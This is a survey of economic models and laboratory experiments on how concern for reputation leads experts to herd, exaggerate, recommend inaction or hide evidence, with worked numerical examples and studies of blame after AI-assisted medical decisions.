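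Rivalry does not necessarily lead experts to reveal more of their evidence. If their errors are independent, nothing a forecaster says changes what the audience thinks of competitors. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a forecaster who wants to look better than competitors then behaves as if they did not exist, provided that rewards depend on the experts' abilities in a simple enough way. Their result does not cover a market in which the expert with the best reputation gets all the rewards.

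Ottaviani and Sørensen derive a schedule of payments that could in principle restore honesty by exactly offsetting what an expert gains from shading a forecast. But whoever sets the payments would need to know how the expert's evidence relates to the truth and to the expert's ability. The theory is hard to test for a similar reason. It predicts that experts' private knowledge would improve on their published forecasts, but researchers rarely have access to that knowledge.

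### Reasons to exaggerate

Experts can be drawn away from the common view, instead of towards it, when they know their own ability and the audience expects a considered estimate instead of raw evidence. Able experts have good reason to trust their own evidence, so their estimates tend to lie further from the common view, and a bold estimate can therefore be a sign of ability.

Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole built a theory of careers on this idea in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996). As Valsecchi describes it, a manager gets a new private signal each period and then decides how much to invest in a project. The manager knows how precise the signals are, but observers have to infer their precision from the investments.

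In an invented example, the usual investment is £100 million and a new signal points to £110 million. A manager with precise signals might give the new signal half the weight and invest £105 million, while one with poor signals should give it only a fifth and invest £102 million. Observers see how much the investment changes and take a bigger change as a sign of better information, so managers overreact to new signals. They also care about the project's returns, which limits how much they overreact.

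The incentive later reverses. A manager whose early information was precise should have little need to change course, so a large revision suggests that the earlier decisions rested on poor information. Experienced managers therefore respond too little to new evidence and may stick with a failing project.

If experts learn about their own ability on the job, Avery and Chevalier's model suggests the opposite pattern, in which beginners copy others and veterans are more willing to differ. The two theories make different assumptions about what beginners know. Prendergast and Stole assume that beginners already know how good they are and need to convince others, whereas beginners who are unsure of their ability have no such knowledge to signal.

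Changing position need not hurt an expert's reputation. In a 2007 model by Wei Li, which Valsecchi also describes, an expert gives a preliminary opinion and then a final one based on better evidence. If able experts' evidence improves faster between the two reports than that of less able experts, a reversal can be a sign of ability, and an expert who never changes position may look weak.

In Gilat Levy's 2004 work on anti-herding, concern for reputation also pushes people away from their audience's prior belief. In these models, an alarming or unusual claim is weaker evidence than it appears, because the speaker may have exaggerated it to look well informed.

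Competition can lead forecasters to exaggerate even when nobody's ability is in doubt. Valsecchi describes a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which many equally able forecasters compete and those closest to the outcome share a prize. A forecast near the common view is more likely to win, but the prize is then split among more people. The forecasters therefore give their private evidence more weight than they would in an honest forecast.

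### An audience that has to choose between two speakers

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) find that an audience can keep an expert honest by how it chooses whom to trust. In their basic model, a judge hears two speakers at the same time. One is an expert who knows the truth, and the other is a quack who knows nothing. The speakers know who the expert is, but the judge doesn't. Each speaker wants only to be chosen, while the judge wants to choose the expert.

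The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The judge has a rough private measurement of it that is never off by more than a known amount, and can reject any claim further than that from the measurement. Similarly, someone who knows a little Roman history can catch an impostor in an obvious mistake. If only one claim is left, the judge knows who the expert is.

A quack is most likely to pass this check by making a moderate claim. If the judge's measurement can be off by up to 0.5, a quack who says 0 will pass half the time, but one who says 1 will pass only a quarter of the time. Ottaviani and Sørensen found the same pull towards the expected answer.

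In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack makes claims that are just as varied as true answers would be. When both claims pass the check, they are equally credible, and the judge favours the more extreme one. This offsets an extreme claim's lower chance of passing, so the quack has no reason to stick to moderate claims. The expert still has no reason to exaggerate, because the truth always passes the check and an exaggeration might not.

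Hörner and Onuchic attribute the difference between their results and earlier ones to the fact that their speakers compete to be picked by a judge. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's models, the expert's reward is the audience's belief, so two equally credible experts with the same prior reputation must get the same reward. A judge who has to pick one of them can treat them differently. If the judge tossed a coin to choose between them, the pressure to say what the audience expects would return.

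The expert remains truthful in versions of the model where the expert is imperfectly informed, the quack knows a little, or the judge starts out trusting one speaker more, though the quack may then make more moderate claims. Hörner and Onuchic apply the model mainly to human raters choosing between two chatbots' answers, and also to media outlets competing for an audience.

Real audiences may not behave like this judge. When both speakers are equally credible, the judge loses nothing by favouring the extreme one but gains nothing immediately either, and an audience could just as easily habitually favour the moderate one. The judge also needs some independent knowledge to check claims against, since otherwise no claim could fail. And the speakers talk simultaneously, so neither can copy the other the way B does in Scharfstein and Stein's model.

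### Conditions and predictions

Leaving aside experts who can avoid judgement by saying nothing, four conditions determine what these models predict.

| Condition | Situation | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the common view | Opinion is close to evenly divided | The first expert reveals which way the evidence points, but may not be able to convey how strong it is |
| | Opinion leans heavily one way, and experts don't know their own ability | Experts endorse the common view whatever their evidence |
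| Knowledge of own ability | Little or none | Later experts usually copy earlier ones, even if errors are independent |
| | Moderate (a private chance of being smart between 0.55 and 0.67 in the example) | Experts copy only if errors are correlated |
| | Good | Able experts reveal contrary evidence, and some weaker ones dissent for show |
| Correlation of errors | Independent | Experts who don't know their ability copy when the common view is still more likely to be right, but conclusive contrary evidence comes out |
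| | Strongly correlated | Experts may copy even at even odds, and may suppress conclusive evidence |
| How the audience rewards experts | It judges the quality of their evidence by the outcome and takes their reports at face value | Experts shade their reports towards what the audience already believes |
| | It judges ability from how far experts depart from the common view, before the outcome is known | Experts who know their ability exaggerate at first and later resist changing course |
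| | It gives a prize to the most accurate forecasters | Forecasters move away from the common forecast |
| | It must choose between two speakers and favours the more extreme when both are credible | The better-informed speaker tells the truth |

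## Why recommending nothing can protect a reputation

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, employers judge a manager who declines to invest just as strictly as one who invests, because either way they learn whether the investment was a good one. In practice, employers often can't learn this about an investment that was never made. If a bank refuses to finance a mine and the mine never opens, nobody finds out whether it would have made money. Nobody can then show that the adviser who opposed the loan was wrong, whereas the mine's losses can expose an adviser who wrongly supported it. Experts therefore have a reason to recommend against acting even when their errors aren't correlated and they have no colleagues to copy.

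### The confidence an expert needs

*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who must recommend either a safe option or a risky one, such as a standard treatment or a new operation. The expert has private evidence about whether the risky option will succeed. If the client takes the safe option, the result reveals nothing about the expert, so the expert's reputation doesn't change. If the client takes the risky option, everyone sees the result, and the expert's reputation rises after a success and falls after a failure. The expert may also get a bonus for a success.

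Suppose the expert thinks the risky option will succeed with probability p. If the client follows the advice, recommending it changes the expert's payoff on average by

p × (gain + bonus) − (1 − p) × loss,

while recommending the safe option changes nothing. So the expert recommends the risky option only if

p ≥ loss / (gain + bonus + loss).

Suppose a success would raise an expert's reputation by 0.05, a failure would lower it by 0.20, and there is no bonus. The expert then has to be 0.20/0.25 = 80 per cent sure of success for a recommendation to be worth the risk. A doctor in this position who gives a new operation a 70 per cent chance of success will recommend the standard treatment, even if those odds make the operation the better choice for the patient. A bonus for success that the doctor values as much as 0.15 of reputation would lower the threshold to 50 per cent.

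Caring more about reputation does not always make an expert more cautious. Without a bonus, an expert who cares twice as much has twice as much to gain and to lose, so the threshold stays at 80 per cent. With the bonus, the threshold rises from 50 to about 62 per cent, because the bonus does not double.

The formula takes the gain and the loss as given, but when observers follow Bayes' rule, both depend on how experts behave. If recommending the risky option is not in itself a sign of ability, the gains and losses of all the experts who recommend it must average out to zero. With a gain of 0.05 and a loss of 0.20, this requires exactly 80 per cent of risky recommendations to succeed. But if every expert who recommends the risky option is at least 80 per cent sure it will succeed, and some are surer, more than 80 per cent of these recommendations will succeed. Observers would then have to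 give less credit for success or more blame for failure, which would raise the threshold again.

Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, deal with this by working out the gain, the loss and the adviser's behaviour together, and by giving the adviser a stake in the project. In their numerical example, half of all advisers are able, and an adviser's estimate of a project's chance of success can lie anywhere between 25 and 75 per cent. A success is worth as much to the firm as a failure costs it, so the firm would like advisers to recommend every project that is more likely than not to succeed. If they did, 62.5 per cent of the recommended projects would succeed. A success would raise an adviser's reputation from 0.50 to 0.56, and a failure would lower it to 0.40. An adviser of average confidence would break even, but one who was only just over 50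 per cent sure could expect to lose

0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.02.

Observers see the recommendation but not the confidence behind it, so they hold the hesitant adviser to the standard of the confident ones.

The adviser's own stake in the project offsets part of this loss. With the stake in the example, advisers recommend a project only if its chance of success is at least 52.5 per cent, so they recommend 45 per cent of projects instead of 50. If the stake were a tenth as large, they would require a 66 per cent chance and recommend only 17 per cent of projects. With no stake, they would recommend none, because an adviser whose project only just met the threshold observers expected would lose by recommending it, whatever that threshold was.

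Lukyanov and colleagues show that a firm can counter this caution more cheaply by compensating advisers after a failure than by paying a bonus for success. Most of a success bonus goes to confident advisers who would have recommended their projects anyway. In the example, compensation for failure costs 39 per cent less. A guarantee that advisers will keep their jobs gives the same incentive as cash. The excess caution depends on advisers not knowing how able they are. Lukyanov and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Chen in which advisers do know, and may recommend too many risky projects.

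### Advice that keeps the audience from finding out

In these two models, a safe recommendation leaves the expert's reputation unchanged. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, find that advising against action can look even more attractive to an expert than such a recommendation. One of their examples is an academic referee who recommends rejecting a paper. If the editor agrees, the paper may remain obscure, and then nobody will question the referee's opinion. Which opinion goes untested depends on the case. A warning of danger, for instance, is tested only if people ignore it.

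In the simplest version of the model, the audience learns the truth if the expert leaves it optimistic enough to act, and otherwise learns nothing. When it learns nothing, it still judges the expert by whether the opinion was plausible to begin with.

Suppose a film critic's impressions are right 70 per cent of the time, and the public gives a film by a little-known director a 40 per cent chance of being good. The critic likes the film, which raises the chance to 61 per cent. If the critic praises it, people will go to see it, and there is a 61 per cent chance that they will agree. If the critic pans it, people who trust the review will be 78 per cent confident that the film is bad, so they will stay at home and go on believing that the critic was right. Panning the film is therefore better for the critic's reputation, even though the film is probably good.

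If the public always learned the truth, this critic could be honest about any film the public gave a 30 to 70 per cent chance of being good. When a bad review can keep people away, the range shrinks to between 50 and 70 per cent. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry, because it hurts new products that people already doubt. Outside the range the audience ignores the reviews, so the critic cannot credibly recommend a good film by an unknown director.

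Camara and Dupuis find that competition between two critics can widen or narrow the range of honest reviews. It widens the range if one bad review would be enough to keep people away from a film, because a rival's praise can bring them back and each critic therefore gains less by hiding a good impression. If it takes two bad reviews to keep people away, competition narrows the range. A critic working alone would have faced a test anyway, but with a rival, two bad reviews can prevent that test.

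### Whether eminent experts are more cautious

*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* is named for its prediction that experts with better reputations will demand stronger evidence before recommending a risk. Suppose a newcomer's reputation would rise by 0.10 after a success and fall by 0.10 after a failure, while an eminent colleague's would rise by 0.05 and fall by 0.20. The newcomer has to be 50 per cent sure of success before recommending the risk, and the colleague 80 per cent. The colleague will therefore recommend fewer risks, but a larger share of them will succeed.

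This holds only under a condition. If p is the expert's current threshold, then as reputation rises,

p × (increase in the gain) ≤ (1 − p) × (increase in the loss).

So for an expert on the borderline, any extra reward for success must not outweigh the extra penalty for failure. Lukyanov and Vlasova try to derive this condition from normally distributed evidence, but their derivation mistakenly has an expert's reputation after a failure fall as the initial reputation rises. Under Bayes' rule, with everything else fixed, a higher initial reputation leaves a higher reputation after a failure.

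The condition does hold in some properly worked cases. In the *Paying for Failure* example, suppose the adviser starts with a reputation of 0.90 instead of 0.50 and observers expect the same cut-off in the strength of the evidence. The gain from a success shrinks from 0.06 to 0.020, and the loss from a failure shrinks from 0.10 to 0.043. Both shrink because observers already have a firm opinion of the adviser, but the gain shrinks proportionally more, so the confidence needed to break even on reputation rises from 62.5 to 68.5 per cent.

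The condition can also fail. If only the most eminent experts can become the government's chief adviser, one more success may be worth more to them than to anyone else. An expert who would gain 0.30 from a success and lose 0.20 from a failure needs to be only 40 per cent sure of success. Lukyanov and Vlasova give a counterexample in which the reward for success grows quickly with reputation and eminent experts take more risks.

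They also suggest that eminent experts are cautious because clients follow their advice more often, so their failures are more visible. In their formula, however, this doesn't affect the threshold, because when clients follow risky advice twice as often, the expert has twice as many chances to gain and to lose. Tighter approval rules therefore reduce the number of risks an organisation takes without changing what its experts recommend. A long career matters more, because an early success can create later opportunities. In a two-period simulation, experts with a reputation of 0.2 took more risks than the one-period model predicts, and experts with a reputation of 0.8 took fewer.

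Camara and Dupuis offer another explanation for caution among eminent experts, one that does not need Lukyanov and Vlasova's condition. Suppose people will see a film if they think it has at least a 25 per cent chance of being good, and they start at 40 per cent. A bad review from a critic who is right 65 per cent of the time lowers this to 26 per cent. People still go and find out whether the film is good, so the critic has reason to be honest. A bad review from a critic who is right 70 per cent of the time lowers it to 22 per cent, and people stay at home. Because the better critic can keep people from checking the review, they can't trust what the critic says about the film. Camara and Dupuis call this the guru effect. It arises only for products that people already think are more likely to be bad than good.

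### When better execution silences the expert

How much a failure reveals about the expert also depends on how well other people carry out the advice. In *Endogenous Vindication* (2025, heavily revised in 2026), Lukyanov and Vlasova study an expert who certifies projects for a series of clients. Clients cannot go ahead without a certificate, and the expert can issue one only if the evidence is favourable. A project succeeds only if it is sound and the client puts in enough effort. When clients make little effort, a failure may well be their fault.

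Suppose able experts are right 90 per cent of the time and less able ones 60 per cent, and an expert has a reputation of 0.80. If clients put in enough effort to make 70 per cent of sound projects succeed, a failure lowers the expert's reputation to 0.72. If effort becomes easier, perhaps because of better tools, and clients make 88 per cent of sound projects succeed, a failure is harder to blame on the client and lowers the expert's reputation to 0.64. In both cases, a success raises it from 0.80 to 0.86.

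Failures have also become rarer, so the expert's reputation still averages 0.80 after a project. Every expert with favourable evidence is equally confident here, so nobody is more hesitant than observers assume, unlike the borderline advisers in *Paying for Failure*. An expert who cared only about average reputation would keep issuing certificates. But if the expert's income from other work depends on reputation, and the expert dislikes risk enough, the larger possible fall in reputation can outweigh all the possible gains. The expert then withholds the certificate. Withholding it leaves the expert's reputation unchanged, so the expert faces the same choice with every later client and never issues a certificate again. Cheaper effort should have benefited clients, but here it leaves them with no projects.

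A cut in the fixed cost of starting a project cannot silence an expert, because it does not change how much effort clients make and so does not change what a failure reveals. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove only that cheaper effort can silence an expert, not that it usually does. Their result also holds only if the expert's other work reveals nothing about ability. If reports on that work occasionally become public, observers eventually learn how able the expert is, and an able expert starts certifying projects again. The wait may be long, though. If a report has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each period, the wait will average at least 100 periods, and clients never recover what they lose in the meantime.

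### How a known bias excuses a wrong report

An expert who has given a wrong opinion can still avoid blame if observers have another explanation for it. In *Anonymous Accountability*, Georgy Lukyanov and Muslim Salakhov study a panel of experts who are each biased towards one of two answers, for example because an industry funds them. Each expert files a signed report and is personally worse off if it goes against their bias. An auditor who knows everyone's bias then names each expert's bias, keeps the biases hidden, or publishes only how many experts lean each way. The truth later comes out, and observers revise their opinion of each expert.

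Consider an industry-funded expert on a panel that has to say whether a chemical is safe. Half of all experts are able. Able experts' evidence is right 80 per cent of the time and other experts' 60 per cent, and experts don't know which kind they are. This expert's evidence shows that the chemical is dangerous. Suppose that the funding is public and that almost every expert reports in line with their bias. If the expert reports that the chemical is safe, observers will learn nothing about the expert's ability, because anyone with the same funding would have said so. The expert's reputation stays at 0.50 whatever the truth turns out to be. A report that the chemical is dangerous would raise it to 0.57 if true and lower it to 0.33 if false. The evidence has a 70 per cent chance of being right, so the average is

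0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.50.

On average, an expert gains nothing by being honest, and honesty upsets the funder. Following a known bias therefore has the same appeal as recommending a safe treatment, even though the truth becomes known.

If the funding is secret, observers cannot tell a biased report from an honest mistake, so a wrong report counts against whoever filed it. The reward for honesty is still small when few experts are honest, because the reports then reveal little about anyone's ability. But as honesty spreads, the reward at first grows four times as fast as it does when biases are public. If 10 per cent of the experts whose evidence conflicts with their bias follow the evidence, honesty improves an expert's expected reputation by about 0.008 when biases are secret and 0.002 when they are public. If all of them follow the evidence, the reward is the same in both cases, because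 bias no longer affects the reports.

Publishing only the number of experts with each bias can work better. Suppose observers learn that ten of twenty experts lean towards "safe", but eleven report "dangerous". At least one expert must have gone against their bias. Observers do not know who it was, so if the chemical proves dangerous, each of the eleven gets some of the credit. The count links all the reports in this way and makes the reward for honesty grow five times as fast as when biases are named, but this figure and the resulting ratio of 1:4:5 apply only to very large panels. In a small panel, the count reveals too much about who holds which bias, and with a single expert it is the same as naming.

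| Experts on the panel | Biases named | Biases hidden | Biases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | just over 4 |
| 50 | 1 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Very large number | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The ratio describes how fast the reward starts to grow when almost nobody is yet following evidence against their bias. It assumes that each expert is equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, and that outsiders cannot work out the biases. Publishing only a count cannot hide the panel members' industry ties if they are already common knowledge. Every expert must file a report, and must do so before seeing the count or anyone else's report.

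If experts behave the same way in both cases, the signed reports and the count together give decision-makers as much information about the chemical as a full list of names and biases would. For some reporting costs and reputational stakes, publishing the count is the only one of the three rules under which any experts follow evidence against their bias in equilibrium. Even then, there is another equilibrium in which they all follow their biases, and publishing the count does not by itself move a panel from one to the other.

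*Anonymous Accountability* also covers questions whose answers never come out. On these questions, the first few experts to follow their evidence can expect almost no reward if biases are named or hidden. If biases are counted, the experts' reports can be partly checked against one another. In a very large panel, the reward then initially grows three-quarters as fast as it would if the biases were hidden and the truth came out.

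## Experiments on reputational pressure and on blame

According to the theory, experts hide evidence to look competent, and observers judge a mistake less harshly when others made it too. Either claim could be true without the other. Experts might copy their colleagues to gain protection that observers never give, or observers might forgive shared mistakes while experts say what they think anyway.

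In an experiment, unlike in real careers, researchers hand out the private signals, so they can see who hides one. But most participants are students playing for a few euros, and their "ability" depends on a random draw.

### Paying people for their reputation

The simplest design puts the reputational incentive into the rules of a game. In *Gregarious Analysts* (Bedke, Bizer and Spiwoks, 2008), 138 people, most of them students at Göttingen, made 24 forecasts of a share price. A computer program gave each player a forecast that was right half the time, and players also saw the forecast of a fictitious community of analysts. For students, copying the community always earned €0.10. Any other forecast earned €1 if it was right and nothing if it was wrong, and the fifth wrong one ended the game and cancelled the player's bonus.

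Under these terms, the best strategy is to follow the program until it has failed four times and then copy the community. Of the 138 players, 108 did this or something close to it. Another 19 copied the community too early, and five were so averse to risk that they chose the safe €0.10 throughout. The remaining six kept dissenting until they lost everything, and told the researchers that they disliked following a majority on principle.

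So most people can recognise a reward for conformity and act on it when someone explains it to them. But Bedke and colleagues themselves decided that a shared mistake would carry no penalty. The experiment had no observers, so it cannot show whether real ones would be as forgiving.

Roider and Voskort (2016), in *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets*, left that decision to other participants. They recruited 90 people in Heidelberg to trade two assets, one of which would turn out to be worth 10 points, at €0.20 a point, and the other nothing. Three investors bought in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones had bought. Each investor was equally likely to get a signal that was right 90 per cent of the time, which made them "able", or one that was pure noise. Nobody knew which kind of investor they were.

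In the first round, investors earned only what they made on the asset. In the second, a third of the participants became employers. They saw what each investor had bought and how it turned out, then bid against one another to hire that investor. The highest bidder received 20 points if the investor was able, so employers had good reason to work out who was able. The winning bid became the investor's wage, which gave investors good reason to care what employers thought.

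The most informative case is a third investor whose signal contradicts the choices of two predecessors who both bought the same asset. By then that asset cost 9.3 points but was worth only 7, given the evidence including the contrary signal. Copying therefore lost 2.3 points on average, while following the signal broke even, so without wages nobody should have copied. If employers set wages as the theory predicts, copying would earn 3.8 points more in wages than dissenting, for a net gain of 1.5 points.

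The share who copied was 44 per cent without wages and 42 per cent with them. Sixty people were investors in both rounds and faced this choice twice in each, once for each asset. In 43 of the 120 pairs of decisions they copied both times, in 14 they copied only without wages, and in 7 only with them. Roider and Voskort concluded that many people follow a trend even when it costs them money, and that concern for reputation does not seem to add much to this.

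The result is weaker evidence against reputational herding than it looks. Even in theory, the net gain from copying was only €0.30. At the highest wages employers actually offered, it was €0.17 for an investor who believed that both predecessors had followed their own signals. For an investor who realised that some predecessors had been imitating, the net result was a loss of about €0.08, because a trend that is partly imitation is weaker evidence of which asset is good. Everyone also played the round without wages first and could keep a copy of their answers, so some may have repeated them.

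The investors' errors were also independent, so the experiment left out the correlated errors on which Scharfstein and Stein built their argument. It does show that a labour market of real people may create much less reason to herd than one in which investors are perfectly predictable and judged by Bayes' rule.

### Telling the audience what it expects

Meloso and colleagues found that participants reported more truthfully about more uncertain outcomes. Their study tested how an audience's prior belief influences reports when there are no colleagues to copy. In the main experiment, 94 people played 64 rounds in pairs. In each round, a computer drew a ball with a coloured shell and a hidden core from one of two urns. In one urn, the shell and core always matched, while in the other the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. The reporter saw the shell and told the evaluator a colour. The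 evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball came from the urn where shell and core always matched. The reporter earned up to €1 a round in proportion to this estimate, and the evaluator earned more for being accurate.

Everyone knew that blue cores were more common. They made up 60 per cent of the total in some rounds and 80 per cent in others. Before seeing the ball, reporters chose whether they would report an orange shell truthfully or call it blue.

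When 80 per cent of cores were blue, calling an orange shell blue raised a reporter's expected rating by about 10 points out of 100, and reporters planned to tell the truth 37 per cent of the time. When 60 per cent were blue, the same lie lowered the expected rating by about 2 points, and they planned to tell the truth 49 per cent of the time. The difference of 12 percentage points is in the direction the theory predicts, but about half of the plans were dishonest even when honesty led to a slightly higher expected rating.

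Individual reporters varied widely around these averages. Whatever the odds, about 41 per cent usually lied and about 30 per cent usually told the truth. Another 15 per cent mostly lied when blue was very likely and mostly told the truth when it was not. This last pattern is consistent with the theory. So is constant lying, because even with 60 per cent blue cores, lying pays better if the evaluator expects reporters to lie. Honesty with 80 per cent blue cores is inconsistent with the theory and may reflect a dislike of lying.

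Some of the dishonesty seems to have come from reporters' doubt that evaluators trusted them to be honest. Another 47 people played against a computer that always believed the reporter. With 60 per cent blue cores, the share of plans that were truthful rose by 17 percentage points, to about two in three. With 80 per cent blue cores, where a trusting evaluator is worth deceiving, it did not rise. Against a different computer, which learned from experience how far to trust reporters, people behaved as they did with human evaluators.

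The experiment could not test whether people exaggerate to stand out, because reporters could lie only towards the expected colour. Every reporter's pay also depended on ratings, so the experiment shows how the odds affect honesty but not how honest the same people would have been with no reputation at stake.

### Committees with an audience

Concern for reputation can discourage copying when experts sit on a committee and have colleagues to consider as well as an audience. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, divided 132 students in Zurich into groups of two committee members and an observer. Each committee had to decide whether a jar was blue or red. Each member had a one in four chance of being told the colour for certain, and otherwise received a hint that was right 55 per cent of the time. Members knew how good their own information was.

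The two members first named a colour simultaneously, then chatted for 90 seconds, then voted. The committee chose red only if both members voted for it, and otherwise chose blue. The observer estimated the chance that each member was well informed, and this rating set the member's pay. In the four rounds that counted, ten extra points of rating were worth 3 Swiss francs. All members were paid this way, and the treatments differed only in how much the observer saw.

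| What the observer saw | Wrong decisions when the jar was blue | Wrong decisions when the jar was red | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision only | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| The decision and each vote | 16% | 46% | 31% |
| The decision, the votes and the discussion | 16% | 51% | 33% |

When the observer saw only the decision, nine in ten members told each other how good their information was, and almost none of them lied. Poorly informed members always gave way to a colleague who named the other colour and claimed to know.

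When the observer could also read the discussion, only half of the members said how well informed they were. Of those who did, four in five claimed to know the colour, and half of those claims were false. Poorly informed members now gave way only 47 per cent of the time to a colleague who claimed to know. Many committees therefore split, and a split committee chose blue, so openness led to many more mistakes about red jars and somewhat fewer about blue ones.

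Here reputational pressure made people less willing to follow a colleague. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, B agrees with A before anyone has heard B's own opinion, so the agreement can look like independent knowledge. In Fehrler and Hughes's experiment, however, members had already named a colour in front of the observer, so switching meant admitting that they had not known. Observers did treat it that way, rating members who named the wrong colour but voted for the right one about 21 points lower than members who had been right throughout. Members who voted for the wrong colour were rated more than 30 points lower.

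Fehrler and Hughes expected that publishing the votes but not the discussion would do no harm, because members could still be frank in private. But the committees made nearly as many mistakes as under full openness. Members who knew the colour deliberately told their colleague the wrong one in 19 per cent of cases. Observers rated each member on the member's own vote and almost entirely ignored whether the group had been right, so misleading a colleague did not lower a member's rating and could make the well-informed member stand out.

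The most recent of these experiments, Renes and Visser's *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (2024), compared committees whose pay depended on ratings with committees whose pay did not. Its 282 participants, in Rotterdam, were either members of two-person committees or evaluators. A committee could reject a project or approve it, and approval gained 110 points or lost 120. Each member had a two in three chance of being able, meaning that their signal about the project was always right. The other members' signals were noise, and members did not know which kind they had. Two able members' signals therefore never disagreed, as in the extreme version of Scharfstein and Stein's model.

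When the members' signals conflicted, approving the project lost 5 points on average. But evaluators knew that a divided committee should reject, so approval suggested that the members had agreed and were probably able. In the treatments with reputational pay, each member received the project's result plus the average of four evaluators' ratings, from 0 to 100. The theory predicted that these committees would approve a third of the projects on which their signals conflicted, and that committees without such pay would approve none. But committees with reputational pay approved such projects no more often than those without it.

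Reputational pay had a much clearer effect on what members said. In some treatments they could tell the evaluators how confident they were in the decision. When members were paid for their ratings, the share of "very confident" statements rose from 28 to 71 per cent, and the share expressing doubt fell from 8 to 3 per cent. Evaluators only partly discounted these claims. Saying "very confident" instead of expressing doubt went with a rating 22 points higher, compared with 33 points when ratings did not affect members' pay.

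Committees lost no points by talking confidently, whereas approving a doubtful project lost them 5 points and raised their rating by less than 3 when evaluators saw their statements. This may explain part of the result, but not all of it, because approval raised the rating by about 10 points when evaluators saw only the decision, and Renes and Visser still found no additional distortion overall. They also saw signs that committees without reputational pay had approved doubtful projects for some reason unrelated to reputation, which would have hidden some of the effect.

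Experts may also want to seem impartial. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2023), in *Public Versus Secret Voting in Committees*, studied committee members who differed in competence and bias and could abstain. In their model, public voting restrains the bias of competent members and secret voting restrains the bias of incompetent ones, so public voting leads to better decisions only when the bias is large. Their experimental results were consistent with this.

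### How observers rated shared and lone mistakes

Two of these experiments also recorded how observers judged people who had gone with or against the common view. In Roider and Voskort's market, the common view was the asset that both earlier investors had bought. In Meloso and colleagues' experiment, it was the colour that everyone knew to be more likely. The table gives the employers' average bid for the third investor, out of 20 points, and the evaluators' average rating, out of 100. For lone investors, the bid is an average of Roider and Voskort's figures for two groups of employers, weighted by group size.

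| Outcome | Employers' average bid | Evaluators' rating, 60% blue | Evaluators' rating, 80% blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the common view | 9.4 | 54 | 56 |
| Right, against the common view | 10.0 | 59 | 59 |
| Wrong, with the common view | 3.4 | 35 | 30 |
| Wrong, against the common view | 1.7 | 15 | 17 |

Keynes was right that failing conventionally harms a reputation less than failing alone. Employers bid twice as much for an investor who had failed along with others as for one who had failed alone, and evaluators' ratings show a similar gap. But his strongest claim, that it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally, did not hold in either experiment. Employers bid almost three times as much for an investor who had succeeded alone as for one who had failed along with others.

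The evaluators' leniency can be explained without forgiveness. In their experiment, an orange report was always honest, so an orange report of a ball with a blue core proved that the shell's colour gave no information about the core. A mistaken blue report was more ambiguous, because the reporter might have seen an orange shell, which correctly indicated an orange core, and reported blue anyway.

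Observers were less lenient towards conventional mistakes than they should have been. When 80 per cent of cores were blue, an evaluator who knew how often reporters lied would have rated a reporter 55 after a correct report of blue and 44 after a mistaken one, a difference of 11 points. Evaluators' actual ratings differed by 26 points. Employers made a similar error when they bid for a third investor who had followed the other two. Their average bid was 6 points lower after a failure than after a success, but given how investors behaved, the difference in value was only about 4 points. If experts expect to be judged like this, conformity protects them less than the models assume.

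Neither experiment was a fair test of Keynes's strongest claim, however. In the symmetric version of Scharfstein and Stein's model, the claim holds only if θ is greater than 2p − 1. Roider and Voskort's investors had a θ of 0.5, and able ones were right 90 per cent of the time (p = 0.9), so θ would have had to exceed 0.8 even if able investors had all made the same mistakes. The able reporters in Meloso and colleagues' experiment had perfect signals (p = 1), so θ would have had to exceed 1, which is impossible.

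The committee experiments have the same limitation. Their able members always had perfect information, so a member whose signal was wrong could not be able, and having a colleague with the same wrong signal did not excuse the mistake. None of these experiments included able people who sometimes see the same misleading evidence, so none could test sharing the blame in Scharfstein and Stein's sense. A fairer test would give observers a pool of experts they have good reason to respect, set those experts a question that even the best often get wrong, and let the able ones make the same mistake.

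### Blame after an unusual decision

Experiments on medical malpractice instead measure how other people judge the person who erred. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) showed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor's choice of treatment harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Each participant read one of the four versions and judged the doctor's liability.

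*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) repeated the experiment with American laypeople and German physicians, and found the same pattern. Participants judged a doctor's decision more reasonable if it was standard care and if it followed the AI system's advice, and most reasonable if both were true. When the system recommended non-standard care, the doctor could meet only one of these conditions, and participants did not judge accepting the advice significantly more or less reasonable than rejecting it. The German physicians were generally more lenient than the laypeople and gave more weight to the AI system's advice.

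So a doctor who harms a patient with a customary treatment can expect milder judgement than one who causes the same harm with an unusual treatment, unless someone or something else recommended the unusual one. That gives doctors a reason to choose customary treatments. But the researchers asked about reasonableness and liability, so the results do not show that participants thought the unconventional doctor was less skilled.

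The law may account for the difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that malpractice law defines negligence as a departure from the customary standard of care. A juror can therefore hold a doctor liable for departing from that standard even while thinking the doctor brilliant. The review recommends that clinicians record their reasons for accepting or rejecting an AI system's advice. This record could help a doctor defend an unusual decision as careful, even if it gives a future employer little evidence of how often the doctor is right.

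Experiments on missed diagnoses come closer to comparing a shared mistake with a lone one. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarise a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which potential jurors considered a radiologist who had overlooked an abnormality on a scan. Jurors were more inclined to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had spotted the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it.

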